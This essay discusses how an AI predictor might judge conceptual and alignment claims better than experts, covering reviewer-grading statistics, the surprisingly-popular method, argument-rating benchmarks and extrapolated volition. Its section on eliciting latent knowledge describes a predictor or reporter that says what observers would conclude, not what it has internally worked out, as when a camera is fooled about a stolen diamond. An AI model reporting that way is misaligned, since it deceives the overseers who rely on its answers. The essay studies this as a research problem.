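Their endorsement raises the probability of x from 50% to only 58%. A rejection would lower it to 14%, because these experts rarely reject such a claim when it is true.

A predictor could easily do this calculation if it knew the 95% and the 70%. For forecasts of benchmark scores, it can get such figures by counting how often the experts turned out to be right, but there is no such record for conceptual questions.

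### Grading experts without an answer key

Statisticians have a partial solution. In 1979 Dawid and Skene studied medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the right answers. They showed how to estimate each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the clinicians.

In a simple version, three reviewers judge many claims, their mistakes are independent, and each is equally accurate on true and false claims. If a reviewer is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is never wrong. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

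2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = a₁ × a₂

Suppose the first and second reviewers agree on 74% of claims, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives a₁ = 0.8, and the first reviewer is right 90% of the time. Without looking up any answers, the same method gives 80% for the second reviewer and 70% for the third.

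But the same agreement rates would result if the three reviewers were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule this out, we have to assume they do better than chance. That is a safe assumption about doctors, but a critic of the experts may dispute exactly this assumption on a moral or conceptual question.

The method also fails badly if reviewers share their mistakes. Suppose the first two reviewers learned from the same teacher, always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while the third works independently and is right 90% of the time. The formula would put the accuracy of the first two at 100% and that of the third at only 66%. A Scientist AI predictor could do better if its records included where the reviewers trained, because it could assign a probability to the latent claim that two of them are repeating one opinion. It would still need some evidence of how often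 that opinion is wrong.

### More popular than expected

Another method uses what experts know about one another. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) asked people for their own answer to a question and for the share of others they expected to agree. They then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg tend to know that others will get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

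This can work even when most experts would endorse x whether or not it is true. Suppose a large group of experts judge x independently, and all of them know the 95% and 70% figures. An expert who endorses x thinks it is 58% likely to be true, so expects about 84% of the group to endorse it, while an expert who rejects x expects about 74% to endorse it.

| | If x is true | If x is false |
|---|---|---|
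| Experts who endorse x | 95% | 70% |
| Average prediction of that share | 84% | 81% |
| Compared with the prediction, x is | More popular | Less popular |

A majority vote would favour x in both cases, but comparing the vote with the predictions gives the right answer each time. A predictor might be able to learn both figures from papers in which researchers give their own views and describe their colleagues' views.

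The method assumes that dissenters know something the majority doesn't. If 4% of people said the Earth was flat and the average prediction was 2%, it would select "flat" as the correct answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy could check for such failures because they used questions with known answers, such as state capitals. Nobody could do that for a dispute about what counts as misaligned, where a small school of thought's view might be selected only because everyone underestimated the school's size.

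### The diamond in the vault

A predictor may answer that x is probably true even if it has computed internally that x is probably false. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021 with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a security camera will show, so it needs some internal model of what is happening in the vault. Engineers then train a *reporter* to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people know the answer.

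One possible reporter reads the answer from the system's model of the vault. Another works out what a person watching the camera would say. They give the same answers in training and differ only in cases such as a thief putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. People can't label such cases correctly because the photograph fools them, so the training labels don't favour the first reporter. The engineers get whichever reporter is easier to produce by training.

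A persuasive safety argument might have a flaw that no one has noticed. A predictor that reports what experts would conclude would still give the argument a high probability of being sound.

Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for compact explanations to avoid much of this problem. If the diamond is gone, that one fact can explain an empty pedestal, a lighter reading on a scale and a stolen diamond for sale the next week, while "A person watching the camera would say it's there" explains none of these. The argument is weaker for moral claims and for whether a thermostat is an agent, because most of the relevant records are people's opinions.

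Bengio (2025) made a more modest claim in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He treated the predictor as answering "true", "false" or "unknown", and argued that, with enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be reliable. At worst, it would confirm only what people would say can be deduced, and answer "unknown" to everything else it had worked out rather than answer falsely.

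That is good enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the answer is "unknown", but it is much less useful for research. In Bengio's worst case, the predictor would be perfectly honest, but researchers would learn nothing from it that they couldn't in principle have confirmed themselves.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that a predictor could have internal representations that it can't express in words, but they argue that their safety theorem doesn't require fully solving this problem. When someone at the talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of latent claims would drift during training. He suggested comparing those meanings with the ones an ordinary language model gives the same words. This could catch a predictor that used "diamond" to mean something else, but "misaligned" would be harder to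 check because people already use it in several ways.

### Disagreeing about something testable

A predictor can most convincingly go beyond expert opinion when part of the question has a checkable answer, as with the acceptability of deploying a model trained with method M. Suppose experts think an oversight plan has a 70% chance of working if a model's written reasoning reveals its real reasons, and 10% if it doesn't. They are 90% sure that it does, so they should give the plan

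0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%

The predictor accepts the 70% and the 10%, but after weighing the published experiments it gives the premise only 40%, so its answer for the plan is 34%. The 30-point difference comes entirely from the premise, which a laboratory can investigate by experiment. If the results support the predictor, the experts have a good reason to change their minds about the plan too.

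One success wouldn't prove much, since a predictor that always disagreed with experts would sometimes be right. A fairer test would be to train a predictor only on data up to some date, then have it assign probabilities to claims that most experts accepted at the time, including some that later failed and some that held up. The predictor would pass if it gave clearly lower probabilities to the claims that failed.

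### A majority that contradicts itself

A predictor can also find contradictions in what experts believe. Suppose three researchers vote on whether a model is misaligned:

| | A model that hides its goals is misaligned | This model hides its goals | This model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Third researcher | No | Yes | No |
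| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent, even though each researcher's own votes are consistent. A perfect forecaster of the majority's votes would give the three claims 100%, 100% and 0%. Those numbers can't all be probabilities of truth, because the first two claims together imply the third. A predictor that estimates truth therefore has to differ from the majority on at least one of the claims.

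Researchers can test for consistency without knowing any right answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called ACCoRD that does this for language models. For instance, it asks one copy of a model for the probability of A and another for the probability of "A and B", which should never be higher than the probability of A. The benchmark has nearly 14,000 such constraints, mostly checked by software, and the index uses the 567 that the team also checked by hand.

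Consistency alone is easy to achieve, though. A predictor that gave 50% to both A and "A and B" would pass that test without being informative. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog also warns that careful reasoning might only make someone's beliefs more coherent. A person who starts from mistaken assumptions could then become perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

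### Does skill at checking arguments carry over?

Bentham's Bulldog finds another proposal, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, more promising. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust the best performers' answers to philosophical questions.

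The plan depends on the same habits working in both science and ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while a moral question may also require the right starting intuitions. He suggests looking for agreement among systems that reason differently, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they have all learned from similar text. In the tests of scientific forecasting, different models' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements.

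*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on whether the skill transfers. It contains 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety and other subjects. Its premise is that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism might both regard the trolley problem as a serious objection. Experts rated each critique on several scales, including how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, and how good it was overall.

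One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The "ought" enters with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. It had treated a report of a belief as the belief itself, which is the confusion that the Scientist AI pipeline is supposed to prevent.

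Newer and larger models generally judged the critiques better than older and smaller ones. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4, where random guessing would score 0.173. The team's best guess was that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, that counts against Shulman's plan, although the result is from 2025.

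Models have improved since then. The 2026 index combines a larger set of rated arguments, called LMCA, with ACCoRD and a set of questions about decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of an estimated practical maximum of about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The rise doesn't show that the skill transferred from mathematics, because developers may also have trained the newer models on more philosophical text. A direct test would give one of two identical models extra training on mathematics and forecasting, then compare how well both judge arguments.

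Results on other tests have been weaker. *ArgBench* (2026) reports that models have a lot of room for improvement in judging and reasoning about arguments. But Qwen3-32b, one of the open models it analysed, reached its word limit before giving an answer on 76% of the questions about argument quality, so its score partly reflects that limit.

A high score on LMCA wouldn't show that a model judges arguments better than the experts do. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain noise, the team estimates that the best possible judge of arguments would score only about 85. A model that reproduced the experts' average ratings, including their mistakes, would score 100.

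The decision theory questions have a similar limit. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable forecaster has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. The benchmark has 130 questions about attitudes toward choices like this, and the index leaves them out. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the 407 questions with correct answers, so it is very good at working through these situations, but this doesn't settle whether to take the open box too.

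Researchers could test whether a model's ratings are better than the experts' by examining the cases where they differ. In the 2025 work, the lead rater reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest models. A stricter test would show experts the model's arguments for its ratings and count how often they changed their own. Researchers would also need to have the model generate arguments for some ratings it had not given, because a persuasive argument can change people's minds even when its reasons are bad. If experts changed their ratings in 30% of cases when the model defended its actual rating and 25% when it defended one it had not given, persuasion would account for most of the effect.

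### What people would conclude with unlimited time

A predictor could also forecast what people would think under much better conditions than any real expert has. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to grow together, as far as their wishes would then agree. In 2012 Paul Christiano gave a more formal version of a related idea, *indirect normativity*. He imagined a simulated person with practically unlimited time and computing power who writes down what the AI system's goal should be. What that person would write is a mathematical fact, but no one could run the simulation, so the AI system would have to estimate the answer.

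Both were proposals for what an AI system should aim at, but a predictor with no aims could estimate the same things. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral facts depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, AI systems should discover them more easily, because those values can be verified. That seems right only for modest improvements in conditions. Researchers can have the predictor forecast what a group will think after a week, a month or a year of study, and then check. If it foresaw 80% of changes of mind after a week, 65% after a month and 55% after a year, its forecast for a thousand years of study would deserve little trust.

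There may also be no single conclusion to forecast. People might accept a principle after a year's study if they read the case for it first, and reject it if they read the case against it first. Someone would then have to choose which reading order counts as reflection.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith explains why this matters for alignment. He thinks an important part of philosophy is deciding how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AI systems will have to do this constantly. His main example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are less sure about emotional rhetoric. An AI system that could predict exactly how a person would react to every possible wording would face much stranger cases. It couldn't always rely on asking the person for guidance,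 because it might predict that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no.

Carlsmith writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy because some of these questions may have no objectively right answer. People may still care a great deal that AI systems extend human concepts in ways people would accept. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do this, since they will understand how people reason, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to. A predictor has a narrower version of this problem, because it might have learned how people would extend a concept but still answer as if the word meant something else.

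Carlsmith also thinks philosophy may be harder to check than other conceptual work. People evaluating a ten-year forecast can at least check how the same method did on one-year forecasts, but ethics never provides such results. Researchers can observe where philosophers come to agree, but not whether they are right. Carlsmith's suggestions include training on excellent human examples, using AI to help people evaluate arguments, inspecting how a model reaches its conclusions, and running experiments on what models conclude when they reflect on their own values. All of these could improve a predictor, but training on human examples would also tie it more closely to the people who wrote them.

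A commenter on the essay worried that AI systems could look philosophically competent without having learned every important part of human philosophy. If the systems were better than people at most other things by then, it might be too late to stop. The commenter later added that there might still be time if the systems recognised this weakness and its implications, but thought they would probably lack that insight too.

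Ecologists count fish with a method that researchers can also use to estimate how much an AI system is missing. Suppose a model and a panel of philosophers separately look for objections to a safety argument. The model finds 12, the panel finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The panel found half of the model's objections, so its 10 are probably about half of all the objections, which puts the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are still missing.

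This method, like the one for grading reviewers, assumes independence, but a model that learned philosophy from the panel's papers isn't independent of the panel and would tend to find the same objections. If 9 objections were on both lists, the estimate would be 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13, and the two lists together already contain 13. The researchers would conclude that almost nothing was missing, however many objections the model and the panel had both overlooked. They would get a better estimate from a panel trained in a different philosophical tradition, especially one whose work was rare in the model's data.
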